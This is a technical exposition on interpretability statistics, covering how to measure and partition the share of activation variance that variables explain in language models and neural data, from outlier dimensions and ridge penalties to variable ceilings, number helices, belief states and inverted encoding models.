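The quickest check is to sort the units by variance and add up the fraction held by the top few. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) did this for a range of models and found moderate concentrations. The largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five about 19%, with a maximum of 31%. A fixed cut-off for large activations is less useful. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found that small models show the same pattern with values well below 100, and looked at the largest activations in each model instead.

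A coordinate with large values does not necessarily add much variance, because a constant adds none. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one coordinate in the last layer of XLNet averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0. If that coordinate were always 180, it would dominate cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between vectors, but would not change the share of variance explained. In practice, the coordinates that the paper calls "rogue dimensions" had both unusually large means and unusually high variance.

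The large values can involve several coordinates, so it also helps to check the principal components. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with large values in their middle layers needed only one or two components to explain 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while other models needed hundreds. Values in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in the first group, were near 8,000, whereas those in Llama-3-8B never exceeded about 40.

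The result can depend on which tokens the analysis includes. For the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the first component accounted for 97% of the variance, but only 3% after they left out the first token of each text. Leaving out the first token isn't always enough, since in Qwen-2.5-7B the first component still accounted for 99.7%. A more general filter removes tokens whose activation vectors are unusually long. When they tested published autoencoders for Qwen models, cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length each removed about 0.8% of the vectors. Each also lowered the unexplained fraction outside the first component from between 92 and 220 times the overall unexplained fraction to about 1.03 times.

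Standardising the units is another option. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, it gives the large coordinate the same variance as every other unit, which raises the variable's share from 1.5% to 5%. It works less well if the large values are spread over many units. If they made up half the variance of every unit, the standardised share would still be half of what it should be. Subtracting the first component and scoring the remainder is better in that case. But this also removes any part of the variable that lies along the component, so the share along the component should be reported too.

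Outlier coordinates are not noise, even when it makes sense to score the rest of the layer without them. Transformer blocks rescale their inputs by an overall magnitude. An outlier coordinate dominates this magnitude and so affects how the model processes all the others, as *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outliers to how common a token is. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that fine-tuning on specific tasks raised the number of outlier dimensions from 2 to 62 in BERT but lowered it from 35 to 27 in Pythia-160M.

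Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and found that the coordinates that dominate similarity are not the ones that most affect a model's predictions. So when outlier coordinates dominate the total variance, a variable's small share of it is weak evidence that the variable is unimportant. Reporting the share both with and without the outliers shows how much they affect it.

### Correlated variables and unique shares

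Even without a dominant feature or outlier, a layer can represent so many variables that each explains very little of the variance. Fitting one encoding map to all the known variables shows how much they explain together. Dividing that total among them is harder because variables in real data are usually correlated.

Suppose a layer encodes a variable z₁ that explains 5% of the variance in its activations, and the layer contains no information about a second variable z₂ beyond what z₁ provides. The two variables have a correlation of 0.8, so z₂ = 0.8 z₁ + 0.6 u, where u has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with both z₁ and the activations. If a is the pattern vector of z₁, fitting an encoding map to z₂ alone gives the pattern vector 0.8 a, and z₂ explains 0.8² × 5%, or 3.2%, of the variance.

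A decoder for z₂ also succeeds, though the best it can do is estimate z₁ and multiply by 0.8. Its decoding score is therefore 0.64 times the score for z₁, or at most 0.64. Someone who tested only z₂ would find a fairly high decoding score and a small but nonzero share of the variance, and could easily conclude that the layer encodes z₂.

A variable's unique share of the variance is the share that the full encoding map explains minus the share that a map fitted without that variable explains.

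| Variables in the encoding map | Explained share |
|---|---|
| z₁ alone | 5% |
| z₂ alone | 3.2% |
| z₁ and z₂ | 5% |

Adding z₂ to z₁ explains no more variance, so the unique share of z₂ is 0. The unique share of z₁ is 5% − 3.2%, or 1.8%, and the remaining 3.2% is shared. Dividing the explained variance into unique and shared parts is called variance partitioning.

The unique share of z₁ is well below 5%, although z₁ is the only variable the layer encodes. With a correlation of 0.99, it would be 0.1%. Two nearly identical variables can together explain a lot of the variance even when each has a tiny unique share, so it is best to report the joint share as well.

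Measurement error creates the opposite problem. Suppose the researcher's measure of z₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with the true z₁, and its errors are unrelated to z₂. Then z₂ gets a unique share of about 0.24%, despite contributing nothing of its own, because it carries some of the information about z₁ that the measure misses. A small unique share is therefore convincing evidence of a variable's own contribution only if the competing variables have been measured well.

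With m variables, or m groups of related variables, variance partitioning produces 2ᵐ − 1 parts, which is 7 for three variables but more than four million for 22. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) used 22 groups to predict brain activity, and proposed giving each group a single number instead. This "product measure" scores each group by how well its part of the joint prediction matches the data. The scores add up to the full model's R², and computing them takes only one fit. But they don't separate unique from shared variance, and some can be negative.

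### Comparing features in speech and text models

Shen and colleagues measured unique contributions of this kind, mainly in BERT and three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: the original, one tuned for speech recognition and one tuned to identify speakers. They described each moment of speech with five groups of features:

- **Acoustics:** 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness.
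- **Phonetics:** the estimated probability of each speech sound.
- **Speaker:** a label for each speaker.
- **Syntax:** part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, position in the sentence and similar properties.
- **Lexicon:** a 100-number vector for each word from fastText, a method that gives a word the same vector in every context.

The study fitted encoding maps to about 230,000 activation vectors from the speech models and 180,000 from BERT, with a fifth of the data held out for testing. It then refitted the maps with one group removed at a time.

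The decoding accuracies for the original wav2vec2, 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for speech sounds, come from classification problems with different numbers of classes and different baselines. They also come from different layers. Speakers were most accurately decoded in layer 12, where accuracy for sounds was only 46.3%, and sounds in layer 9, where accuracy for speakers was 63.6%.

The encoding maps gave the opposite ranking. In both the original model and the one tuned for speech recognition, removing acoustics or phonetics raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker labels did. Tuning further reduced the contribution of speaker identity and made phonetics more prominent in the upper layers.

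Tuning for speaker identification had a much larger effect. In layers 9 to 12, the full map explained most of the variance, but without the speaker labels it explained almost none. From about layer 7 upwards, removing acoustics or phonetics made almost no difference. A decoder could still recover speech sounds from the top layers with better than baseline accuracy, although information about the sounds accounted for a negligible part of the variance. Another version of wav2vec2, tuned by other researchers to identify speakers from different recordings, looked much like the original model, so the result may depend on the tuning data or procedure.

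For syntax, the main concern was that words and grammar are correlated. A classifier could predict a word's part of speech from its fastText vector with 62.8% accuracy, so a decoder that seems to find syntax in a layer might be finding words. In BERT and both speech models tested, removing the lexicon raised the unexplained variance more than removing syntax did. But removing syntax also raised it, even with the lexicon still in the map. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what the lexical features explain. This is reasonable if "lexical features" means the fastText vectors. These vectors are an imperfect measure of what a model encodes about a word, so syntax may explain some of the variance only because it corrects for their errors, like z₂ in the example with measurement error.

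The size of a feature group also affects its contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexicon from 100 numbers to 25, the same size as the acoustic group, it kept about 57% of its contribution, and with 10 numbers it kept about 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of the same features across models more than rankings of different features within one model. But size can't explain why acoustics contributed more than speaker identity, since the acoustic group had only 25 measurements and the speaker group had roughly 250 labels. As a further check, they shuffled a group's values instead of removing them, which keeps the number of inputs the same, and got almost identical results.

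### How ridge penalties distort small shares

Shen and colleagues fitted their maps with ridge regression, which researchers often use when there are many correlated features. Ridge adds a penalty to the squared error: a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. This keeps weights from growing large just to fit noise in the sample, but it can distort small unique shares.

One distortion is that ridge regression divides credit between correlated variables, because splitting a weight between two similar variables reduces the sum of squared weights. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose λ, counted per input, is half the variance of each variable. The joint fit then gives z₁ a pattern vector of 0.53 a and z₂ one of 0.25 a, although the layer doesn't encode z₂ separately. Removing z₂ and refitting with the same λ slightly lowers the share of variance explained, so z₂ appears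 to have a unique share of 0.09%.

Ridge can also hide real contributions. If a variable is uncorrelated with the others, a penalty equal to its variance halves its weight and reduces its share by a quarter. This matters most for variables with little variance, such as labels for rare categories. A label for one speaker among 250 has a variance of about 0.004, so a per-input penalty of 0.004 roughly halves its weight but shrinks the weight on a feature with variance 1 by less than half a per cent.

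A single penalty has to suit all the features at once, and a large group of weak features may need a much stronger penalty than a single informative variable. Banded ridge regression gives each group its own penalty. If Xᵢ contains the features in group i, bᵢ their weights and y the activity of one unit, it minimises

‖Σ Xᵢbᵢ − y‖² + Σ λᵢ‖bᵢ‖²

This is the same as rescaling each group by 1/√λᵢ and then running ordinary ridge regression. Cross-validation chooses the penalties by testing how well different combinations predict data left out of the fit. As Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain, this also selects among the groups, because a group that doesn't improve the prediction gets a penalty so large that it effectively drops out. In the example, a large penalty on z₂ and a small one on z₁ would bring the unique share of z₂ back to about 0.

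An earlier brain-imaging study in which people watched films illustrates the benefit of banded ridge. Features describing the objects and actions in a scene predicted activity in low-level visual areas, which seemed to suggest that these areas represent meaning. But in natural films, the content of a scene is correlated with the motion on the screen. A banded ridge model fitted to both groups of features together used the motion features rather than the semantic ones in the low-level areas.

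Banded ridge can't separate groups of features that contain the same information. If two groups are identical, it may use either one or both, depending on details such as where the search for penalties starts. Trying every combination of penalties also becomes impractical beyond three or four groups, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues use random search or gradient descent.

With hundreds of thousands of activation vectors, the best penalty is often small, and ordinary ridge regression may do little harm. Shen and colleagues chose a new penalty for each fit but applied it to all the features in that fit. The large differences they report are unlikely to depend on sharing one penalty across features, but a unique share of variance below one per cent might.

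### When nobody has a list of variables

Joint fitting accounts only for variables that researchers have thought of. Sparse autoencoders can provide further candidates because they learn their directions from the activations. Researchers can then interpret some of these features and measure how much of the variance they explain.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the activations at the last token in layer 9, then looked for a feature for each name that responded strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when the other name was. The most selective feature explained 3.4% of the variance, the top ten 21.2% and the top fifteen 30.7%. The full autoencoder explained 99.7%.

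The features Munigety had interpreted therefore explained less than a third of the variance, even though the activations came from a narrow task. He suggests that the rest may concern the place, the object, the sentence structure or something unanticipated. Because the sentences follow a template, a joint encoding map from the names, places, objects and word order could test this directly. The 30.7% figure is specific to these sentences, and the same fifteen features would probably explain much less in ordinary text, where far more varies. The figure was also calculated by keeping the autoencoder's original directions and switching off the other features, so refitting an encoding map to the fifteen features could raise it.

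Even with a complete list of variables, some of the residual may depend on combinations of them, as it did in Cagnetta and Acevedo's model. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) separates such effects in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence follows a hidden rule that the model has to infer, such as the probabilities of a biased die. The paper describes each activation vector as the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the rule, a vector for the current token, and a remainder.

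An additive map fits the rule and the token by giving each its own pattern vectors, while a fuller map gives every combination of rule and token its own average. If the fuller map explains more variance, the extra variance comes from an interaction, meaning that the effect of the rule depends on the token. That variance partly depends on the decoded variable, even though the additive map leaves it in the residual.

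The variance that the fuller map leaves unexplained must depend on something else in the earlier text. Yan and colleagues expect it to vanish in long sequences if the next token depends only on the rule and the current token, because those two are then enough to make the prediction. They found that it does not vanish for sequences with hidden strings of balanced brackets, where the model has to keep track of a longer history.

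## Choosing the form of the variable when every form explains little

An encoding map can also miss variance because the researcher entered the right variable in the wrong form. If the researcher enters a number z as a single quantity, the predicted activation vector can only move along a straight line as z grows. If they enter it as cos(2πz/10) and sin(2πz/10), the predictions lie on a circle and repeat every ten numbers. Adding z to these features stretches the circle into a helix. The most flexible form is a separate 0-or-1 label for each value, which gives every number its own prediction. Ordinary regression can fit all of these maps because each is a weighted sum of its features.

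Decoding scores are a poor way to choose between the forms. If a layer places numbers on a helix with little residual around it, one decoder can recover z and another the cosine, both with scores close to 1. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. A linear decoder recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the average activation vectors for the 150 possible counts lie on a twisting curve through about six dimensions, not on a straight line.

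We can use encoding maps to distinguish a line from a curve, because the two forms predict different activation vectors. But when one form explains 1.5% of the variance and another explains 3.6%, both look like failures unless we know the most that any form could have explained.

### The ceiling for a variable

Write m(z) = E[x|z] for the average activation vector over all inputs with the value z. Let f be any function, linear or not, that predicts an activation vector from z. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

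E|x − f(z)|² = E|x − m(z)|² + E|m(z) − f(z)|²

There is no cross term because x − m(z) averages to zero among inputs with the same z, while m(z) − f(z) is the same for all of them. The first part doesn't depend on f, and the second is zero when f = m. So the best possible prediction is the average for each value. The law of total variance shows how much it explains:

Cov(x) = Cov(E[x|z]) + E[Cov(x|z)]

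The first term on the right is the variance between the averages, and the second is the variance among inputs that share a value. Taking traces and dividing by the total gives the ceiling for a variable:

ceiling for z = tr Cov(E[x|z]) / tr Cov(x)

No function of z can have a larger explained share. This ceiling depends on the variable, whereas the spectral ceiling depends only on the activations and the number of features. The same ratio appears in sensitivity analysis, which divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs. *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs* (2013) derives it as the natural extension of the Sobol index, a standard measure, to outputs with several coordinates.

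Combining the two equations gives the share of any particular form:

explained share = ceiling × R² of the form on the averages m(z)

Each average is weighted by how often its value occurs. Suppose the variable is a whole number from 0 to 99 and its ceiling is 4%.

| Form | Features | Explained share | Fraction of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1.5% | 38% |
| Helix | 3 | 3.6% | 90% |
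| Label for each value | 99 | 4% | 100% |

The helix captures nearly all of the change in the average activation vector as the number changes, while the line misses most of it. The labels reach the ceiling by construction, so we can't infer the shape from their score. The helix is a good description because it reaches 90% of the ceiling with three features.

No form of this number can explain the other 96% of the variance, which comes from other variables or from effects of the number that depend on them. If a number moved the activations one way in English sentences and the opposite way in equally common French ones, the two effects would cancel in the average. The ceiling on explained variance would then be 0, even if the layer encoded the number perfectly within each language.

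### Estimating the ceiling

With real data, the averages contain sampling error, which looks like variance between values. Suppose the researcher in the example has 1,000 inputs, ten for each number. On the data used for fitting, the labels will explain about 13.5% of the variance instead of 4%, because 99 features can fit a lot of noise. The helix will explain about 3.9%, so it will seem to reach only 29% of the ceiling.

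The ceiling should therefore be estimated from held-out data, but this estimate can be too low. Errors in the averages, each taken over only ten inputs, now add to the prediction error, and the labels score about −5.6%. The helix has far fewer weights to estimate and scores about 3.2%, well above the supposed ceiling. With 100,000 inputs, the two estimates of the ceiling nearly agree, at 4.1% and 3.9%.

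A better method for small samples is to split the inputs into two halves and, within each half, average the activation vectors for each value of z. The researcher subtracts the overall mean, multiplies matching entries of the two averages for each value, sums over units and averages over values. The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero and the result is an unbiased estimate of tr Cov(E[x|z]). Tokens from the same document have to stay in the same half, or their shared content will count as an effect of z.

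If z is continuous, few inputs share the same value. Researchers can group nearby values or fit a flexible nonlinear map, but each method covers only some functions of z, so its held-out score is a lower bound on the ceiling, apart from sampling error.

Even a perfect estimate of the ceiling includes variance due to other variables that vary with z. In the earlier example of two correlated variables, the ceiling for z₂ is at least 3.2%, although the layer encodes only z₁. A form fitted to z₂ might then describe how the layer encodes z₁. Designing the inputs so that the other variables are independent of z removes this problem, but this is impossible when one variable is a function of another.

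### Noise ceilings in brain research

Neuroscientists also divide a model's score by the best attainable score, which they call the noise ceiling, but their ceiling accounts for variation in the measured response when the same stimulus is repeated. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* attributes this variation to breathing, attention, adaptation and the measurement itself.

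Researchers can measure this variation by presenting each image more than once. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* used data with three responses per voxel to each image. The noise variance is the variance of the responses to each image, averaged over images. Subtracting it from the total response variance leaves the signal variance, the part that differs consistently between images. The noise ceiling is the signal variance divided by the total variance.

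Suppose a voxel's responses have a total variance of 10 and a noise variance of 6. The signal variance is 4, so no model of the stimulus can explain more than 40% of the variance in single responses. A model with an R² of 0.1 explains a quarter of the explainable variance. Averaging three responses to each image before testing the model reduces the noise variance to 2 and raises the ceiling to 4/6, or 67%.

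Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that the method assumes the brain responds the same way to every repetition. If people get tired or learn the images, real changes in their responses count as noise. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* instead estimated the ceiling from how well the other participants' average data explained each person's data, and divided its models' held-out R² by that ceiling.

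The repeated-measurement ceiling also comes from the law of total variance, with the identity of the stimulus in place of z. A deterministic network has no noise variance, so its noise ceiling is 100% in every layer, and dividing by the ceiling leaves the explained variance unchanged.

The ceiling for a variable is used in the calculation the same way as a noise ceiling, but it means something different. Once a model reaches a voxel's noise ceiling, no better model of the stimulus could explain more of the variance. A helix that reaches 90% of a number's 4% ceiling explains 3.6% of the layer's variance, and none of the remaining 96.4% is noise. Reporting the 90% without the 3.6% is therefore misleading.

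### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) compared forms for the number variable in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations rose almost linearly with the number, and a Fourier analysis found patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They therefore fitted an encoding map with nine features: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Before fitting, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components.

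They scored each form by its effect on the model's answer. They ran the model on a different sum, replaced the activation vector at the first number with the one that the form predicts for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities.) These are the results for GPT-J, each at the form's best layer:

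| Vector inserted | Rise in logit | Fraction of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activation vector | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles only, without the linear feature | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The first row is a ceiling. GPT-J processes text from left to right and the text before a never changes, so the activation vector at that token depends only on a, and a separate label for each number would reproduce it exactly. The ceiling for a is therefore 100% in these activations, but it would be lower in ordinary text. The experiment can show which form suits the number, but not how much of a layer's variance numbers usually account for.

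Periodic features clearly did better than a smooth polynomial of the same size. The advantage held when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. The evidence for a helix over plain circles is much weaker, since the linear feature adds only 0.38 to the logit. The ranking also depends on the task. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the principal components scored 6.65 and the helix 5.16, so the activations contain structure that the helix does not capture.

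A further test showed that a line with a high R² may still be of little use. A line fitted to GPT-J's first 50 principal components had an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for numbers from 0 to 99. Adding numbers by their positions on the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, 2026) re-examined the same three models on addition and multiplication. They read the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, and found the directions in which the average activations for different values differ by more than chance. Within those directions only, they fitted encoding maps for six shapes and compared them with a cubic curve.

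The score was the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the observed activations under a form, averaged over all the weights the form allows. A more flexible form spreads its probability over more possible patterns, so extra features raise the evidence only if they improve the fit enough to offset this. Across 1,457 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing, a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes with the number) had the highest evidence in 1,208. A torus, which combines two circles with different periods, had the highest evidence in 230, and a plain helix in only 2.

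This result counts against the helix less than it seems to. The plain helix in the comparison has one period, whereas the earlier helix had up to four, and the ribbon includes the plain helix as a special case. Kumar and colleagues call their result a refinement. Evidence measures how certain the choice of form is, not how much more variance that form explains. It accumulates over inputs, so with thousands of arithmetic problems, a slight change in radius could decide the comparison while barely changing the share of variance explained.

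The study also tested whether each shape came from the quantity under study or from a related one. Kumar and colleagues listed the related quantities in advance, removed their directions from the activations and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the shape's advantage over the cubic curve did not grow, and they classed the shape as inherited from the related quantities. Inherited shapes were expected because the steps of arithmetic depend on each other. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so the average for each final digit mixes the averages for such products. This dependence partly explains the 81%, but the result confirms that a well-fitting shape can easily come from a correlated variable.

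### Fits to averages

Many studies of shape report how well a form or a few components describe the averages, which is only the second factor in the formula for the explained share. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six principal components explained 95% of the variance among 150 average activations, one for each character count. That figure doesn't measure how much of the variance between individual tokens depends on the count.

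*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that, for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B, three components captured 96.8% of the variance of the averages, while an idealised helix captured 69% of the variance over individual tokens. The second test is harder because it includes the scatter around each average, and because the procedure could rotate the helix to fit the data but not change its shape.

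Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, warn that average activations can form a neat curve even if few individual tokens lie near it. They also found good decoding without neat geometry. In three language models, a decoder predicted the order of magnitude of numbers in text with a best held-out R² between 0.54 and 0.69, but the averages needed four or five components and showed no clear progression from small to large.

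The same caution applies when testing whether models represent numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), the language models with the most orderly number representations had an average R² of 0.95 for a logarithmic fit and 0.73 for a linear fit. A straight line fitted to a perfectly logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 would have an R² of 0.80, so the linear score is not evidence for a linear scale. The paper plots the numbers along the first principal component, which explained only 27 to 35% of the variance in three of these models.

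*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the logarithm of a number explained 55 to 63% of the variance in the dissimilarities between pairs of numbers, while its number of digits explained 8 to 15%. These figures are not shares of activation variance.

### Belief states

The variable can also be a list of probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows the rules of the process but sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state after each token, and the list of these probabilities is called the belief state.

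Shai and colleagues fitted a linear decoder from the activations to the correct belief state and scored it by mean squared error. In a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the decoder recovered this fractal from 64-dimensional activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the decoder to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the decoder's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

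These controls show that the activations contain the beliefs, but they don't compare beliefs with a rival variable. Shai and colleagues made that comparison using a process with 36 belief states, some of which lead to identical predictions for the next token. Distances between the decoded points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The activations therefore contain more than the next-token prediction. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the decoder was fitted to beliefs, which gives beliefs an advantage.

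Later studies show why a high decoding score does not establish that beliefs are the right form. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a decoder for beliefs in one set-up reached an R² of at least 0.83 before the network was trained, and at least 0.998 afterwards. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested a rival account of pretrained language models, in which the activations track only beliefs based on the last few tokens. If that account were right, the full beliefs should be equally decodable from sequences that keep only short-range correlations. The paper concludes that the activations contain information beyond correlations between neighbouring tokens.

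*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) defines a measure of how much of the activations the beliefs account for, which none of these scores captures. The measure is the share of the activations' variance explained by the belief coordinates of interest, within an encoding map fitted to all the belief coordinates.

Natural text is a harder case because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, the variable kept its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote about 102 million tokens of text, Jerpelea pushed its activations at each token along one of eight unrelated directions, chosen by the current state. Jerpelea then trained a second, smaller transformer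 on the text alone.

A ridge decoder from the smaller model's activations to the correct beliefs about the state reached an R² of 0.49. For a model trained on text whose states could jump to any of the other seven, the R² on the same documents was 0.41, so most of the score doesn't depend on having learned the ring.

Jerpelea then averaged the activation vectors for each state and checked whether the eight averages lie on a ring. At first they seemed to, but correlated variables were again a problem, because the ring might have come from activations that encoded the previous state, which was always a neighbour of the current one. When Jerpelea averaged only over tokens before the first change of state, the ring no longer appeared in the top two principal components.

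Fitting a cosine and a sine directly to the order of the states still explained 38% of the variance of the averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true order fitted best. In the comparison models, it ranked near the middle. Every arrangement uses the same two features, so none is more flexible than another. But 38% is modest, since the average over all the arrangements is always 2/7, or 29%. It is also a fraction of the most that the state could explain, not of the total variance.

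### A good fit to the wrong code

A form of the variable can predict activations for new inputs better than chance without being the form the system uses. A simulation in neuroscience treated the numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli and the 17 binary digits of each number as the activity of 17 voxels. An encoding map, fitted to 90% of the numbers, predicted the binary digits from the five decimal digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, the analysis compared the predicted pattern with the actual patterns of all 10,000. On average, the correct pattern matched the prediction more closely than 70% of the patterns did, compared with 50% expected by chance. This result was highly significant, even though the simulated brain region contained no decimal code.

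The map succeeds because both codes carry information about size. The first decimal digit largely determines whether the binary digit for 65,536 is on, so the map can separate large numbers from small ones, but it can predict little else. In the regression, the five decimal digits explain only about 4 to 5% of the total variance in the binary digits. The ceiling for the number is 100%, because a number completely determines its binary digits. Comparing the variance explained with this ceiling therefore shows that the form is wrong, which the identification test does not show.

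The decimal map fails partly because it enters each decimal digit as a quantity. The last binary digit is 1 for odd numbers, and the last decimal digit explains 3% of its variance when entered as a quantity but 100% when entered as ten separate labels. In a large layer, you couldn't detect this problem from the raw share of variance explained. If the binary digits made up 4% of the layer's variance, the decimal map would explain about 0.2% of the total, and so would a perfect description of a variable that made up only 0.2% of the variance.

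Reaching the ceiling doesn't show which form the network uses either, because later layers may use only part of what the form describes. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that the language model Qwen compares two numbers using a linear representation, although it represents numbers along a curve. In the example with a 4% ceiling, a network could likewise use the line to compare numbers, even though the helix explains more than twice as much of the variance.

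## Reading a value out by inverting the fitted map

We can invert an encoding map to find the value of the variable that best accounts for a new activation vector. Neuroscientists call a map used this way an inverted encoding model. It needs no separately fitted decoder and, with a good estimate of the residual covariance, gives an error bar for each reading. The reading and its error bar both depend on how the inversion treats the residual, so the choice of method matters a great deal when the residual is most of the variance.

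### Fitting and inverting, step by step

In *Decoding time-resolved neural representations of orientation ensemble perception*, Yashiro, Sawayama and Amano (2024) used the method to find out when the brain registers the average tilt of several striped patches. They recorded electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) while people looked at six patches at a time.

They began by choosing channels, which are functions of the variable that serve as the features of the encoding map. There were six, each responding most strongly to one of six orientations. Next, they showed people patches that all had the same orientation, so that they knew the value of every channel on every trial, and fitted the weights by least squares. The result is a matrix W with one row per electrode and one column per channel. Each column is the pattern vector of its channel. If g is the list of channel values, the fitted model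 is

x = W g + e

Finally, they recorded the same people looking at patches with mixed orientations and used the new signals to solve for the channel values. The average orientation was most strongly represented 400 to 700 milliseconds after the patches appeared.

In a network, the channels can be any of the forms from the previous section, such as a number, its cosine and sine, or a label for each value. If they are a cosine and a sine with period 10, the two recovered values give an angle, which determines the number's last digit.

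Ordinary inversion picks the channel values ĝ whose predicted activation vector lies closest to the new one, which means minimising |x − Wĝ|². Setting the derivative to zero gives WᵀWĝ = Wᵀx, and therefore

ĝ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀx

This works only if there are at least as many units as channels and no channel's pattern vector is a combination of the others.

### Why a large residual harms ordinary inversion

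Substituting the model for x shows that ĝ equals the true channel values plus an error, (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀe. For a single variable with pattern vector a, the variance of this error is aᵀSa/|a|⁴, which is the residual variance along a divided by |a|².

Suppose a layer has two units, with a pattern vector of (1, 1) and uncorrelated residuals of variance 9 and 0.09. The variable being decoded has variance 1, so it explains 2 of the total variance of 11.09, or 18%. Ordinary inversion averages the two units, which gives an error variance of (9 + 0.09)/4, or 2.27. This is worse than always guessing the variable's mean, which gives an error variance of 1.

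The trouble is that ordinary inversion counts a mismatch in either unit equally, although a mismatch of 1 is unremarkable in the first unit and very unusual in the second. Weighted inversion corrects for this by minimising (x − Wĝ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − Wĝ) instead, where S is the residual covariance. The solution is

ĝ = (WᵀS⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀS⁻¹x

and its error covariance is (WᵀS⁻¹W)⁻¹. No other linear readout that returns the correct values in the absence of a residual has a smaller error variance. In the example, weighted inversion relies almost entirely on the second unit, and the error variance falls to 1/(1/9 + 1/0.09), or 0.09.

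| Readout | Weights on the two units | Error variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the mean | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary inversion | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.27 | −1.27 |
| Weighted inversion | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Directly fitted decoder | 0.009, 0.909 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Ordinary inversion can work even when the variable explains little of the variance. In the earlier layer with 4,096 dimensions, the variable explained only 0.24% of the variance, but the residual was the same size in every direction. S is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so the two formulas agree, and both give an R² of 0.90.

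Ordinary inversion loses accuracy when the residual is concentrated in a few directions and the pattern vector overlaps with them. Suppose one of the 4,096 coordinates has massive activations, with a residual variance of 9,900, and the pattern vector has equal entries on all coordinates. That one coordinate raises the error variance of ordinary inversion from 0.10 to 0.34. Weighted inversion gives the coordinate almost no weight, so its error variance stays at 0.10. Anyone using the ordinary formula on a transformer should therefore check for massive activations first.

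### The relation to a directly fitted decoder

For a single variable, weighted inversion and the best linear decoder both give the units weights proportional to S⁻¹a, as the derivation of the decoding score showed for the decoder. They differ only in scale. With q = aᵀS⁻¹a as before, the weights are S⁻¹a/q for weighted inversion and S⁻¹a/(1 + q) for the decoder.

The decoder's output is therefore the inverted reading multiplied by q/(1 + q), which pulls it towards the mean. This makes little difference unless q is small. In the earlier layer where q was 0.1, the decoder had an R² of 0.09, whereas weighted inversion had an error variance of 10 and an R² of −9. Both outputs have the same correlation with the variable. A strongly negative R² from an inverted map can therefore be a problem of scale, which can be checked using the squared correlation. In the two-unit example, rescaling would raise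 the R² of ordinary inversion only to 0.31, because its weights also point in the wrong direction.

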